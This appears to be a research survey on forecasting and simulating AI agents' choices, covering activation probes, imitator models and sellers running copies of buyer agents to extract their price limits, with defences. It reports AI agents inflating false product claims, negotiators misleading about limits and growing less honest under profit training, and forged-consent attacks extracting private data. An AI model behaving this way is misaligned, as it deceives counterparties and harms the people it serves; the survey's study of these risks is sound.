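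*Temporal Predictors of Outcome in Reasoning Language Models* (David, 2025) reports results for probes that forecast whether a model would solve a math problem. After only four tokens of reasoning, their AUROC was 0.84 and their accuracy was 0.76. A prediction based only on difficulty would have been about as accurate. Half of the problems were easy and half were hard, and Qwen3-8B solved 85.1 percent of the easy ones and 32.1 percent of the hard ones. Predicting success on every easy problem and failure on every hard one would therefore have been right about 76.5 percent of the time. The probes did detect more than difficulty, since their AUROC was still 0.77 among the easy problems and 0.72 among the hard ones.

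In the tool experiments, the best probe's AUROC was above 0.9 for both models on both sets of tests before the model had written any reasoning. It dropped about 5 percent of the way through the reasoning and climbed back to nearly 1 by the end. The probe's prediction at the start matched its prediction at the end more than 80 percent of the time, and its prediction at the end almost always matched what the model did. The early and late predictions matched less often for a larger model, GPT-OSS-20B.

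A seller who could predict with 80% accuracy which of two identical boxes a model will choose could earn up to 60 cents on a $1 box. But predicting whether a model will call a tool is easier, because a person could often do it by checking whether any listed tool fits the request, and there is no similar clue for predicting a choice between identical boxes.

However, the activations also affect the decision, rather than only reflecting the wording of the request. Esakkiraja and colleagues calculated the average difference between the activations that preceded a tool call and those that didn't, then added or subtracted that difference while the model ran. At the strongest settings, when the models reasoned before answering, this flipped between 11 and 79 percent of their decisions, depending on the model, the tests and whether the difference was added or subtracted. Pushing the activations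 in an unrelated direction flipped none. Whoever runs the buyer's model might therefore be able to push it toward the empty box instead of having to predict which box it will buy.

### Forecasting only when confident

A probe can abstain when its confidence is low. Ashok and May (2025), in *Language Models Can Predict Their Own Behavior*, trained probes on a model's activations at the last token of the prompt to forecast the answer the model would give after writing out an explanation. They mainly used Llama 3.1-8B. They set each probe's confidence cut-off so that forecasts above it were right at least 90 percent of the time on a separate set of examples. Below the cut-off, they let the model write its explanation as usual.

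On eight sets of multiple-choice questions, the probes were confident about an average of 37 percent of the questions. Across 27 sets of various kinds, the method reduced computation by an average of 65 percent and never lowered the share of correct answers by more than 1.4 percentage points. This accuracy result makes the probes look better at predicting the model's answers than they are, because a probe that gives the right answer when the model would have given a wrong one counts as a success. The probes tended to be wrong on questions that the model also got wrong.

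A seller can also use a cut-off, selling only to buyers whose choices her probe predicts with high confidence. Suppose the probe makes confident predictions for about 37 percent of buyers, about 90 percent of them correct, and she has to guess for the rest. If she sells to everyone, her accuracy is about 0.65, and with $3 prizes she loses an average of nearly 6 cents a sale. If she uses the cut-off, she makes an average of 70 cents a sale. With $2.10 prizes, the cut-off matters much less, because she loses only 5 cents on average when she guesses.

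He and Jiralerspong (2026), in *Context-Answer Metamodels*, trained models to forecast a language model's average activations over its whole answer from its activations on the prompt, before the answer began. They mainly studied Qwen3.5-9B, using 500,000 prompts with four sampled answers to each. Some of their models also forecast how much the answers would vary from one run to the next. On prompts like those in training, the best of these models ranked prompts by variability with a correlation of 0.83, though it overestimated the amount of variation by about half. A forecast of variability would help a seller find out whether a choice was close.

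The forecasts also improved probes for unwanted behavior, such as deception, but some of the gains were small. He and Jiralerspong also found that activations from an older model, Qwen2.5-7B, predicted the answers of Qwen3.5 and Google's Gemma 4 almost as well as those models' own activations. A seller might therefore be able to run a small, older model on each new offer, but she would still need recorded activations from the buyer's model to train the forecaster.

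A probe applied before the reasoning starts can't distinguish runs that will end in different choices, because a given prompt produces the same activations in every run, apart from rounding noise. At best, the probe predicts the model's most common choice and is right with probability p, the share of runs in which the model makes that choice.

A probe takes much less computation than a full run. Suppose the offer and the customer's instructions take up 1,000 tokens and the model writes 2,000 tokens of reasoning. A full run processes all 3,000 tokens and produces the last 2,000 one at a time. The probe needs only the first 1,000, which a computer can process together. That saves two thirds of the work and nearly all the waiting. Most of the effort goes into collecting examples to train the probe. Ashok and May found that fewer than 1,000 were often enough, while He and Jiralerspong's training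 set required two million answers.

### Interrupting the reasoning

A seller can also start a run and stop it early. In *Reasoning Theater*, Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026) compared two ways of finding out what a model would answer partway through its reasoning. One was a probe, and the other was forced answering, which cuts off the reasoning and makes the model answer at once. They tested two large open models, DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-OSS 120B, on four-option multiple-choice questions.

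The results depended on how hard the questions were. On MMLU, a general-knowledge test, both methods could usually predict the model's final answer from the start of its reasoning. In 215 of 522 cases with DeepSeek-R1, the probe's confidence in one answer stayed at or above 90 percent throughout. On graduate-level science questions, both methods started near chance and improved gradually as the model reasoned. Stopping DeepSeek-R1 once the probe was confident enough preserved 97 percent of its original score and saved 68 percent of the tokens on the easier questions and 50 percent on the harder ones.

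Linear probes on single tokens performed near chance at this task, so Boppana and colleagues had to use probes that combine the activations of many tokens. *Monitoring the Internal Monologue* (2026) reports a similar gap in forecasting a model's behavior from its reasoning. Probes on the last token had an AUROC of about 0.7, while probes that took the average or maximum over tokens reached up to 0.974.

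Larger models settled their answers earlier. On the general-knowledge test, probes could find the answers of the 671-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1 almost immediately, while probes on the 1.5-billion-parameter version started near chance accuracy. The large model could probably recall answers that the small one had to work out. A more capable buyer might therefore be easier to predict on a simple purchase, but no easier on one that requires a long calculation.

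*SPORK* (Bai, Lv and colleagues, 2026) applies forced answering to agents that use tools. After the first token of reasoning, it branches off a second thread of the same model and makes it write a tool call immediately. With Qwen3-32B, the second thread named the tool that the first eventually called in 74.6 to 99.6 percent of cases, depending on the benchmark. It was much worse at the details of the call. On GAIA, a set of research questions, it got them all right only 7.6 percent of the time when forced at the start, 61 percent after four fifths of the reasoning, and 97.5 percent at the end. A forecaster could therefore learn early that an agent will search the web, but usually not what it will search for. Similarly, in a sale, an agent's choice of box may be easier to predict early than its exact bid.

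The forced call took 0.35 seconds when it reused the model's work on the prompt, while the model needed a median of about 35 seconds for a whole GAIA question. The probability the model assigned to the tool's name averaged 0.90 when the forecast was right and 0.46 when it was wrong, so a forecaster could use it to judge which forecasts to trust.

Late in the reasoning, an outside seller would predict the buyer less accurately than Bai and colleagues' system. The system's second thread continues the text that the first has written, but the seller can't see that text. Her own copy of the buyer would make different random draws and so write different reasoning. The further she let it run, the better she could predict what that copy would do, and her accuracy about the buyer would approach p² + (1 − p)², the figure for one complete run.

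### A small model as a stand-in

A seller who doesn't have the weights of the buyer's model can train a smaller model to imitate it. *LEAP* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) does this to speed up agents. A small model guesses the large model's next few actions, and the large model checks all the guesses at once. The small model, Qwen3-0.6B, was trained to imitate Qwen3-32B, which is about 50 times its size. The training used only the situations the large model had faced and the actions it took, without its reasoning or internal states.

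The table shows how often each forecaster matched the action that Qwen3-32B had taken. A match required the same tool with the same details.

| Benchmark | Trained 0.6B model | Untrained 0.6B model | Qwen3-32B without reasoning | Qwen3-32B run again |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAGI (planning) | 75.0% | 12.8% | 76.6% | 97.3% |
| TaskBench (planning) | 75.2% | 25.0% | 84.8% | 96.9% |
| τ²-bench (telecom support) | 63.7% | 8.0% | 42.5% | 65.0% |
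| BFCL (tool use in conversation) | 66.7% | 2.0% | 62.6% | 91.9% |

On the telecom tasks, the large model matched its own earlier action only 65 percent of the time, and the tiny imitator did almost as well. This fits the formula for one run, because a complete copy loses most of its advantage when the model's own choices vary. With its reasoning turned off, the large model predicted its own actions on these tasks less accurately than the imitator did.

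The imitator ran much faster than the large model. On the telecom and tool-use tasks, a round of up to two forecasts took 3 to 4 percent as long as one decision by the large model. On the planning tasks, a round of up to three took 16 to 18 percent as long. Trained on a quarter of the OpenAGI data, the imitator matched 71.5 percent of the large model's actions, compared with 77.1 percent when trained the same way on all the data. Xu and colleagues also trained it while the agent was working, and its match rate on OpenAGI reached 53 percent after 25 tasks and 67 percent after 75. A seller could do something similar with records of her own sales, if her customers used the same model and she knew roughly what input it received.

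Even capable stand-in models do much worse if they haven't been trained to predict the agent. In *Speculate with Memory*, Li, Ye and colleagues (2026) had GPT-4.1-mini guess the next action of two stronger models, GPT-5.4 and GPT-5-mini. It was exactly right between 12.5 and 20.5 percent of the time on two sets of web-browsing tasks, one of customer-service tasks and one of research questions. The researchers then gave it a memory of earlier runs, including its own repeated mistakes, which actions usually follow which, and what the stronger model did in similar situations. The best combination for each benchmark raised its accuracy to between 17.4 and 27.5 percent. *Speculative Actions* (Ye, Ahuja and colleagues, 2025) reports accuracies of up to 55 percent for fast models that guess an agent's next move in games, online shopping and web search.

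These rates can't be compared directly with a box seller's accuracy. An agent browsing the web may have hundreds of possible next actions, so predicting the exact one a fifth of the time takes skill, while a random guess between two boxes is right half the time. The gain from memory is more useful to the seller because it came from past behavior alone, without access to the stronger models' weights.

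### Asking the model what it would do

The query that takes the least compute is to describe the situation to the model and ask how it would behave. In *Strangers to Themselves*, Blandfort and Pawar (2026) tested how accurate such answers are. They measured how often 12 models and model settings showed particular behaviors in nine kinds of test, such as giving up a correct answer when the user objects. They then compared several ways of predicting in which situations each model would show the behavior most often, scoring the predictions by correlation, where 1 is perfect and 0 is useless.

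| Basis for the prediction | Average correlation with what the model did |
|---|---|
| The model's answer about itself, from a description | 0.04 |
| The same, after seeing the exact test questions | 0.24 |
| The model's answer about "capable AI agents in general", after seeing the questions | 0.28 |
| Other models' answers about themselves, after seeing the questions | 0.35 |
| How other models actually behaved | 0.53 |

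A seller who wants to know how a model will treat her offer would therefore do better to test the offer on other models than to ask the model itself. The three frontier models in the study, Claude Sonnet 5, GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek V4 Pro, were not detectably better at predicting their own behavior than smaller models were. Models also reported less harmful behavior when asked about themselves than when asked about AI agents in general.

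Other models' behavior is a poor guide to a particular model's behavior where models differ a lot. The correlation between the two was 0.89 for finding loopholes in a task's scoring, but −0.09 for one of the two tests of whether agents break company policy. Where models differ that much, the seller needs records of the particular model. Blandfort and Pawar gave a separate model, Claude Sonnet 4, each model's record in other situations, and its predictions had an average correlation of 0.28 with the models' behavior, compared with 0.19 when the models predicted themselves from the same records.

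*Me, Myself, and π* (Naphade, Bhargav et al., 2026) reports more success with self-prediction. The study gave models ethical dilemmas with two possible actions and had each model reason through every dilemma ten times to measure how often it chose each action. It then asked the model to forecast, without reasoning, which action it would choose after reasoning. GPT-5.2's forecasts matched those choices more closely than its answers did when it was told to solve the dilemmas immediately. Across this and three other tasks, models predicted themselves somewhat better than other models predicted them.

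Both findings can be true. Naphade and colleagues asked about one exact prompt at a time, and the forecast was in effect a very short run of the model on that prompt. Blandfort and Pawar asked for rates across situations, which a single run can't show. A model's advantage in predicting itself may also come more from similarity than from special access to its own workings. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) describes research in which models predicted other models better the more similar they were, with no extra advantage for predicting themselves. *Can LLMs Introspect?* (2026) reports that an earlier experiment that did find such an advantage used models specially trained to predict themselves. If similarity explains the advantage, a seller who can't get the buyer's exact model would do nearly as well with a closely related model from the same company.

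### Where the shortcuts fail

In almost all of these experiments, the forecaster received the same input as the agent. A seller usually won't know her customer's private instructions or the contents of his agent's memory, and this missing information is likely to reduce her accuracy more than using a method that takes little compute. In Xu and colleagues' experiments, the imitators were much less accurate on unfamiliar tasks. On OpenAGI, the imitator matched 82.2 percent of the large model's actions in tasks whose sequence of actions had appeared in its training, and 64.5 percent in the rest. When the researchers trained it on one planning benchmark and tested it on the other, it matched fewer than 30 percent.

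Information the agent looks up while deciding, such as a live price, causes a similar problem. In the customer-service tasks, Li and colleagues had GPT-4.1-mini guess what the company's database would return before guessing GPT-5.4's next action. It predicted the action correctly 12.7 percent of the time without memory and 19.9 percent with it. The seller of boxes can avoid most of this problem by writing an offer that gives the agent nothing to look up.

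Without knowing the buyer's random draws, she also can't predict with accuracy above p, whichever method she uses. Most of the decisions in these studies had a better and a worse option, or at least a usual choice, which pushes p toward 1. Two boxes with the same price and prize give a model no reason to prefer either, but it can still have a strong habit, like the one Foster found of taking whichever option comes first.

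## What does a counterparty gain by running copies of an AI negotiator?

A seller with two identical boxes only needs to know which one a program will pick, but in most other sales she would rather know the most it will pay. Suppose a buyer's agent accepts any price up to a limit the buyer has set, which is a whole number of dollars from $0 to $1,023. The seller has a copy of the agent, including its instructions, and can reset it after each trial. She first offers the copy a price of $512. If it accepts, the limit is at least $512, and if it refuses, the limit is at most $511. Each new offer halves the remaining range, so she finds the exact limit among the 1,024 possibilities in ten trials.

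If an AI buyer's limit is $700, the seller tries $512, $768, $640, $704, $672, $688, $696, $700, $702 and $701 on copies of it, and then asks the real agent for $700. If each trial costs 5 cents, the search costs 50 cents.

Suppose the item costs the seller $400 and she initially considers every buyer's limit equally likely. Without a copy, the best single price she can ask is $712. She makes a sale about 30 percent of the time and earns an average of $95 per buyer. With a copy, she sells to everyone whose limit is above $400, which is 61 percent of buyers, and earns an average of $190 per buyer. The buyers' average gain falls from $47 to zero.

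An agent that chooses partly at random might accept $700 in one trial and refuse it in the next, so a single answer no longer halves the range. The seller has to estimate the probability that it accepts each price. About 385 runs at one price are enough to estimate this to within five percentage points with 95 percent confidence, whatever the true probability is. Those runs would cost her about $19. She often needs less precision. If the item costs her $400, asking $700 beats asking $600 when the agent is more than two thirds as likely to accept $700 as $600. A few dozen runs will show whether it is, unless the ratio is close to two thirds.

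### What the copy must share with the original

The seller in this example had everything that affects the agent's decision: its model weights, instructions, memory and whatever its tools would return.

The right weights matter because different models bargain and shop differently. Allouah, Besbes and colleagues (2025), in *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?*, had AI shopping agents choose among eight products in a mock online store. Claude Sonnet 4 picked one fitness watch 45 percent of the time, while GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash picked it about 25 percent of the time. Running an old version of the same model can also mislead a counterparty, since the preview version of Gemini 2.5 Flash favored products in the bottom row of the page and the official release favored the top row.

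An AI negotiator's instructions can matter even more than its weights. In *When LLM Agents Negotiate*, Liang and Xu (2026) ran 9,840 negotiations between AI buyers and AI sellers, using nine models from three companies. When the same model played both sides, the buyer's average share of the gains was 40 percent for OpenAI's models, 50 percent for Google's and 70 percent for Alibaba's. But the prompts also stated how patient each side was, meaning how much value a deal lost with each round of delay, and these patience levels explained 90 percent of the variation in shares that the experiment's design produced. An owner can write any level of patience into his agent's prompt, however much he really loses from delay, so a seller who has the right model but guesses the wrong patience could badly misjudge the agent.

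An agent's memory, like live prices, can change between the trial and the sale. If the agent remembers that the seller conceded last week, it may hold out longer than a fresh copy would.

Liu, Wang and colleagues prove in *Scaling Inference-Time Computation via Opponent Simulation* (2026) that the harm from an imperfect copy grows only in proportion to its errors. If the copy's probabilities are off by at most five percentage points at each of the agent's five turns, the seller's estimate of what a strategy will earn is off by at most 25 percent of the largest possible gain. With $300 at stake, that is at most $75.

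A seller who lacks only the buyer's private instructions can write her own, run the agent with a limit of $500, then $600, then $700, and compare its offers at each limit with the real agent's. Rani (2026), in *Behavioral Privacy Leakage in Agentic Negotiation*, describes an agent that bids $2,600 for an insurance policy, then $2,850, then $2,950. The shrinking steps suggest a budget of about $3,000. Rani trained three kinds of prediction program on simulated negotiations with budgets between $2,000 and $8,000. They guessed the budget to within about $300 in 82 to 83 percent of cases, compared with 10 percent for always guessing the middle of the range. Every simulated agent raised its offers by the same formula, so real agents' budgets would probably be harder to infer.

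### When the copied agent gains too

Copying doesn't always help one side at the other's expense. In what Kovařík and colleagues call a *simulation game*, one player in an ordinary two-player game can give up some payoff to simulate the other, then make the best reply to what she learns. The other player has to choose his program without knowing whether she will simulate it. The program can't react to being simulated, perhaps because it can't tell that it is a copy.

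In their main example, Alice has $100,000 in savings and is thinking of letting an AI from a company called Bobble manage it. If the AI cooperates, it earns $50,000, which she and Bobble split equally. But Bobble could instead have the AI steal all $150,000. Since Alice expects this, she walks away and neither gains anything.

Bobble then shares some of the AI's code, so that Alice can pay a programmer $7,000 to simulate it. If Bobble were certain to cooperate, Alice would save the $7,000 and trust it without running the simulation, and Bobble would then do better by stealing. The game instead has an equilibrium, a pair of strategies that neither side can improve on alone, in which both choose at random.

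Let d be the probability that Bobble steals. Simulating saves Alice $100,000 whenever Bobble would have stolen, so it is worth exactly its cost when

d × $100,000 = $7,000,

which gives d = 0.07. Let t be the probability that Alice trusts blindly instead of simulating. Bobble earns $25,000 by cooperating and t × $150,000 by stealing, and these are equal when t is 1/6. Alice therefore simulates five times in six. Her average gain is 0.93 × $25,000 − $7,000 = $16,250, and Bobble's is $25,000.

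If simulation were cheaper, Alice would still simulate five times in six, but Bobble would steal less often. At a cost of $2,000, Bobble would steal 2 percent of the time. At $20,000 or more, Alice would no longer gain anything by simulating. The old equilibrium, in which she walks away, also remains, so sharing the code makes cooperation possible but doesn't guarantee it.

Kovařík and colleagues prove that simulation can make both players better off in a broad class of games where the only obstacle is a lack of trust in the simulated player. In a zero-sum game such as the two-box sale, where one side's gain is always the other's loss, only the simulator can benefit.

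In some other games, only the simulated player benefits. In one example, he has a move that is better for him whatever the simulator does. Without simulation he makes that move, and he gets 1 while she gets 2. If she is likely to see his move before replying, he does better to commit to his other move, because her best reply to it is better for him. He then gets 2, and she gets slightly less than 1.

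A buyer can benefit when a seller runs ten trials on copies of his agent to find its limit. The trials reveal the limit in the agent's instructions, which needn't be the most the buyer would really pay. Suppose the item is worth $700 to him and costs her $400. If he gives his agent a limit of $700, she charges $700 and he gains nothing. If he sets the limit at $450, she finds that every copy refuses to pay more. She sells for $450, since a $50 profit is better than none, and he gains $250. He wants her to run the copies, because if she guessed and asked for $550, his agent would turn down a deal worth $150 to him.

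This depends on the seller always making the best reply to what she finds. Kovařík and colleagues assume she does, and acknowledge that the assumption limits how widely their results apply. A seller with many customers might refuse $450 to discourage others from setting low limits.

Simulation can also hurt both sides if their cooperation depends on the simulated player being able to keep something private. For example, a company might not send its agent to a supplier who could copy it and learn how the company negotiates with everyone else. Both would then lose a profitable contract.

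### When the copy reveals only probabilities

Alice could run a copy of Bobble's AI to see exactly what it would do, unless the AI used private randomness. She would then learn only how likely it was to steal. *Game Theory with Simulation in the Presence of Unpredictable Randomisation* (Kovařík, Hammond and colleagues, 2024) shows that such randomness can remove all the benefit of running the copy.

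In their version, Alice may lend Bob's robot $100,000. If the robot cooperates, Alice and Bob each gain $20,000. If it doesn't, Alice loses the $100,000 and Bob gains it. Simulating the robot costs Alice $2,000. When she could see the robot's actual choice, both she and Bob could gain, as in the Bobble example.

Now suppose she sees only the robot's probability of cooperating. If Bob planned to submit a robot that always cooperates, he could switch to one that cooperates 99 percent of the time, and she would still lend to it after simulating. At 85 percent, her expected gain from lending is 0.85 × $20,000 − 0.15 × $100,000 = $2,000, which just covers the cost of the simulation. But once she has paid for the simulation, she will lend to any robot that gives her a positive expected gain, which means any robot that cooperates more than 83.3 percent of the time. Bob therefore submits one that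 cooperates 83.5 percent of the time. Her expected gain from lending is then only $200, so simulating isn't worth $2,000 to her. Without simulation, Bob has no reason to cooperate, so she doesn't lend.

The gains return if Alice has a third option, which is to trust the robot partially, for example by putting the money somewhere safer but less profitable. With partial trust, she and Bob each gain $10,000 if the robot cooperates, and he takes only $25,000 from her if it doesn't. If the robot cooperates less than about 88.3 percent of the time, she prefers partial trust, which is worth much less to Bob, so he doesn't let the rate fall below that.

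In the resulting equilibrium, Alice sometimes simulates and sometimes trusts partially without checking, while Bob occasionally submits a robot that always steals. If simulation costs $2,000, Bob submits that robot about 8 percent of the time, and on average Alice gains about $3,400 and Bob about $17,200.

Kovařík, Hammond and colleagues also show that if the simulated player needs some privacy, revealing only the probabilities of its choices can be better for the two sides together than revealing the exact choice. Working out whether simulation would improve a game's outcome is NP-hard in general, so no known efficient method works for every game.

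### Testing offers on shopping agents

Sellers can already use copies to find out what makes a shopping agent buy. *Agentic Share-of-Search* (2026) describes a tool that lets sellers study how their own products perform with the kind of agent researchers built to test AI shoppers.

Allouah and colleagues measured what a seller could gain this way. They had a shopping agent make 200 purchases from a page of eight products, shuffling the positions each time, and recorded how often it chose each product. A second model then used the results to rewrite one product's description to appeal to the agent, without inventing any features. After 200 more purchases with the same shuffles, the product's share had risen by an average of 2.7 percentage points with Claude Sonnet 4 as the shopper, 4.8 with Gemini 2.5 Flash and 5.6 with GPT-4.1.

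In three quarters of the tests, the new description made no statistically significant difference. In the others, some of the gains were very large, such as 23.6 points for a phone cover with Gemini and 21.8 points for a mousepad with GPT-4.1. A seller with copies of the shopper could try many descriptions and publish only the ones that worked, though she would need a second set of trials to check that their gains weren't due to chance.

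Her results might not carry over to customers who use a different model. When the eight products were identical apart from their positions, GPT-4.1 strongly favored the first column, Claude Sonnet 4 favored the two middle columns, and Gemini 2.5 Flash favored the third and fourth. Moving a product from the bottom right corner to the middle of the top row would make Claude five times as likely to choose it, but moving it to the top left corner would give only half that increase. Telling the agents to ignore position made little difference.

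Sellers can also tune their descriptions without running any copies. In *Toolflation*, Tang, Bai and colleagues (2026) built two markets, each with ten real data-collection tools, one for Amazon and one for Instagram. Each tool had its own AI agent, which could rewrite the tool's description every round. The agent saw the other descriptions and how often buyers had chosen each tool in the last round, and was told only to get its own tool chosen more often. The buyers were two commercial coding agents, Claude Code and Codex, which saw only the descriptions. The researchers ran every tool on every question beforehand, so they knew which tools could answer each question.

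Five models acted as sellers. With all five, the tool descriptions claimed more and more over time, including data that the tools usually failed to return. In seven of the ten combinations of model and market, the best tool's share fell by at least ten percentage points. With four of the models, buyers still mostly chose tools that worked. With Gemini 3.8 Flash, the sellers copied one another until buyers couldn't tell the tools apart and often chose one near the top of the list. The share of buyers' questions that were answered fell from 89 to about 30 percent in the Amazon market, where choosing at random would have achieved 28 percent, and from 77 to 40 percent in the Instagram market.

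Even the successful sellers in these markets mostly took sales from one another. The experiment shows that a seller can learn a lot about buyers from public sales figures, but the damage came from the claims in the descriptions. A seller who rehearsed on copies of the buyers could do the same damage faster.

### Practicing on copies of a negotiator

A negotiator can also use copies for practice. In *Instructing LLMs to Negotiate using Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026) trained a buyer to bargain against a seller that ran on the same base model, Qwen3-30B. The buyer's score was its share of the gap between its budget and the seller's cost, or zero if there was no deal. They blocked the seller from accepting a price below its cost, so the buyer couldn't learn to trick it into selling at a loss.

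Training raised the buyer's average score from 0.01 to 0.77, while GPT-5.4 scored 0.40 against the same seller. In one example, the buyer had a budget of $56 for a product listed at $70. Before training, it opened at $50 and soon offered the full $56. After training, it opened at $10 and settled at $30.

The trained buyer kept roughly three fifths of its lead over GPT-5.4 when it faced a seller it had never met in training. Against that seller, which ran on GPT-5.4, the trained buyer scored 0.41 and GPT-5.4 scored 0.18 as the buyer. Its lead was about 0.23, down from about 0.37 against the seller it had practiced on. The trained buyer scored higher but closed fewer deals, 75 percent compared with 91 percent for GPT-5.4. It did better than the other models against sellers that begged or insulted it, but scored only 0.12 against one that refused almost every offer.

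The same kind of training works for sellers. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Sell*, trained a seller to bargain with several simulated buyers at once, each with a secret maximum price for each product. The seller matched or beat much larger models, including in markets and price ranges it hadn't seen in training.

Liu and Wang's team at Google Research tested opponent simulation, a method that needs no training. Before each move, the negotiator generates five possible replies. It plays each one out to the end of the negotiation against a model that imitates the opponent's behavior in earlier rounds, then uses the reply that did best. In the main tests, the opponent ran on Gemini 2.5 Flash. The method raised the average reward of a negotiator running on Qwen3 by 18.5 points when it was the seller and by 10.0 when it was the buyer. Claude Sonnet 4 gained only 2.8 and 3.0 points,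 with margins of error of 2.1 and 1.5. Letting the negotiators reason for longer without simulating the opponent helped much less, and sometimes made them worse. The imitation became more accurate with more rounds to draw on, so a seller who deals with the same agent repeatedly may not need that agent's weights.

Attacks on agents that hold private data carry over in a similar way. *Searching for Privacy Risks in LLM Agents via Simulation* (2025) describes a search for messages that would get simulated agents to reveal other people's information. One type of attack, forging a message of consent from the person whose information was sought, worked in three of five trials on an agent that ran on a different model and used a real email program.

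### Knowing the limit and using it

These results seem to conflict with *Counterparty Modeling is Not Strategy* (Cosentino, Shekkizhar and colleagues, 2026), which found that accurate information about the other side didn't reliably help negotiators. Two copies of Qwen3-235B bargained over a car's price, color, warranty and seven other terms. In some negotiations, the researchers gave one side a ranked list of the other's top priorities. They ran 100 negotiations for each arrangement and scored each side's result from 0 (no better than walking away) to 1 (ideal).

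When only the seller had the list, its average score fell from 0.446 to 0.402, and the buyer's rose from 0.650 to 0.719. The seller's loss is small enough to be chance, but it clearly didn't profit. When only the buyer had the list, its score rose by just 0.016. In their written reasoning, the models correctly identified what the other side wanted, but they tended to concede it without asking for enough in return. The first price either side mentioned predicted the final price much better than their actual preferences did. Requiring the models to state, before each offer, what they would give and what they wanted in exchange didn't help.

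Knowing the other side's exact limit didn't help either. In *Used Car Salesbots?* (Miceli-Barone, Belle and Cohen, 2026), pairs of models haggled over groceries and other cheap goods. In some negotiations, one side knew the other's limit, while the other side knew only a range containing its opponent's limit. A skilled bargainer with that advantage should get most of the gains from the deal, but the informed side got less than half with every model.

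| Model | Informed seller's share of the gains | Informed buyer's share of the gains |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 29% | 32% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 28% | 35% |
| GPT-5.2 | 33% | 37% |
| GPT-5.5 | 41% | 33% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 42% | 35% |

The uninformed side opened with an ambitious price, and the informed side moved toward it. The informed models also made misleading claims about their own limits, but gained nothing by it.

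Both experiments tested whether a model can turn a fact about its opponent into a good bargaining plan. A seller who can run copies of the agent can skip that step. She doesn't have to understand why the agent accepts $700 and refuses $701, because she can try both prices on the copies and use the one they accept. This is probably why the negotiators that tested moves on an imitation of their opponent improved, while those that only had information about it did not.

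She can also leave the last step to ordinary code, which doesn't drift toward the other side's opening price. *SovereignNegotiation-Bench* (2026), a test of agents that bargain on behalf of individuals, uses a rule-based opponent. If the agent reveals its limit, the opponent offers exactly that and holds firm. Since the opponent always behaves the same way, researchers can replay a negotiation without the sentence that revealed the limit and see how much worse that sentence made the agent's deal.

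*Diagnosing LLM Negotiation Agents Beyond Deal Rate*, by Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), describes a way to separate the two weaknesses. A model bargains with a simulated opponent, first without information about the opponent's limit, urgency and attitude, and then with that information. Any gap that still remains between the model's result and the best possible result comes from using the information badly.

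Training may close that gap. Miceli-Barone and colleagues found that training models to make as much money as possible made them better bargainers but less honest. The failures in the table therefore offer a buyer little protection once the seller has found the buyer's limit.

### Secret instructions

A buyer's simplest defense is to keep his agent's instructions secret, so that the seller's copies of the agent don't include his limit. The agent then has to avoid revealing the limit in conversation. *Whose Side Is Your Agent On?* (2026) tests this with a seller's agent that has instructions to ask $15,000 for a used Honda Civic, accept no less than $12,000, and never reveal that it has a minimum. The buyer opens by asking for the lowest price the agent would accept.

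An agent that refuses to answer that question can still reveal a good deal by its behavior. This one is also instructed to end the conversation politely if the buyer offers less than $11,500. A buyer who could start fresh conversations could find that figure by seeing which offers made the agent leave, and infer that the minimum was probably not much higher.

The owner can also check offers with code the model can't override. Liang and Xu found that the weakest models in their experiment agreed to contracts that lost money for one side in 19.2 percent of negotiations, compared with 0.6 percent for mid-level models and none for the strongest. A counterparty with copies could search for terms that produce this mistake. A program that calculates the profit before the agent signs would prevent the mistake, and the program wouldn't need to be secret.

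### Private randomness

Rani tested whether an agent could hide its budget by adding random noise to each offer. The noise was large in the first round and shrank to zero by the last. It reduced the accuracy of programs that predicted the budget from 82 to 83 percent down to 33 to 40 percent. It also lowered the share of negotiations that ended in a deal from 97 to 90.4 percent and made negotiations take about 1.4 times as long.

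This probably overstates the protection against a seller with copies. The prediction programs had learned from agents that didn't add noise, but she could train hers on the noisy version. If she could restart the negotiation with the real agent 100 times, she could average its opening offers and cut the noise to a tenth. Rani's main analysis also assumes an observer who doesn't take part in the negotiation. A seller who takes part could stall until the last round, when under Rani's formula the agent offers its whole budget with no noise.

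The agent could instead draw its limit at random, after the seller has made her copies. Suppose again that the item costs her $400 and is worth $700 to the buyer, and that the agent draws a limit between $400 and $700, with every value equally likely. She can learn only this range from her copies. Her best price is $550, which the agent accepts half the time, so she and the buyer gain an average of $75 each. The buyer does better than with a fixed limit of $700, which gains him nothing once she finds it, but worse than with a fixed limit of $450, which gains him $250 if she checks it and accepts. Half of the possible deals also fail, so unlike a coin flip between two boxes, a random limit makes the buyer give up some purchases he would have liked to make.

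### Limits on queries

If the seller can reach the agent only through its owner's service, the owner can limit how many trials she runs. A limit works poorly against the halving method, because the first few trials narrow the range the most. Three trials narrow a $1,024 range to $128, and six narrow it to $16. The owner could do better by having the agent remember what it told her and treat all her inquiries about one purchase as a single negotiation, though she could get around this by using several names.

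A query limit is more effective if the agent also randomizes. With 20 trials at one price, the seller's estimate of the probability of acceptance could be off by about 22 percentage points in either direction, instead of five. But the limit applies only to copies that run on the owner's service, so the seller can still run a model with public weights on her own computer, or pay for the same commercial product and write her own instructions. A query limit also wouldn't have stopped the sellers in Tang and colleagues' markets, who needed only the public count of how often buyers had chosen each tool.

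## Do AI systems reason in the way the offer exploits?

A seller who has run copies of a buyer's agent may know exactly which box it would buy, but she earns nothing if the agent declines the offer. An informed evidential reasoner will decline. Researchers have begun to measure how often language models reason causally instead.

### Skill and attitude

In 2024, Caspar Oesterheld and colleagues published a set of multiple-choice questions about Newcomb-like problems, now called DTBench. *Introducing the Conceptual Reasoning Index* (Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2026) describes 407 skill questions, which have correct answers, such as what CDT would recommend in some situation, and 130 attitude questions, such as whether to take one box or two. Claude Fable 5 answered 98 percent of the skill questions correctly in August 2026. Random guessing would score 40 percent, according to the research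 group Epoch AI.

The 2024 study found that more skilled models agreed with EDT more often on the attitude questions. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 reports the same pattern among the company's recent models. Giving a model more computing power per question raised both its skill score and its agreement with EDT. If these answers predict behavior, a seller will find fewer causal reasoners among the strongest models.

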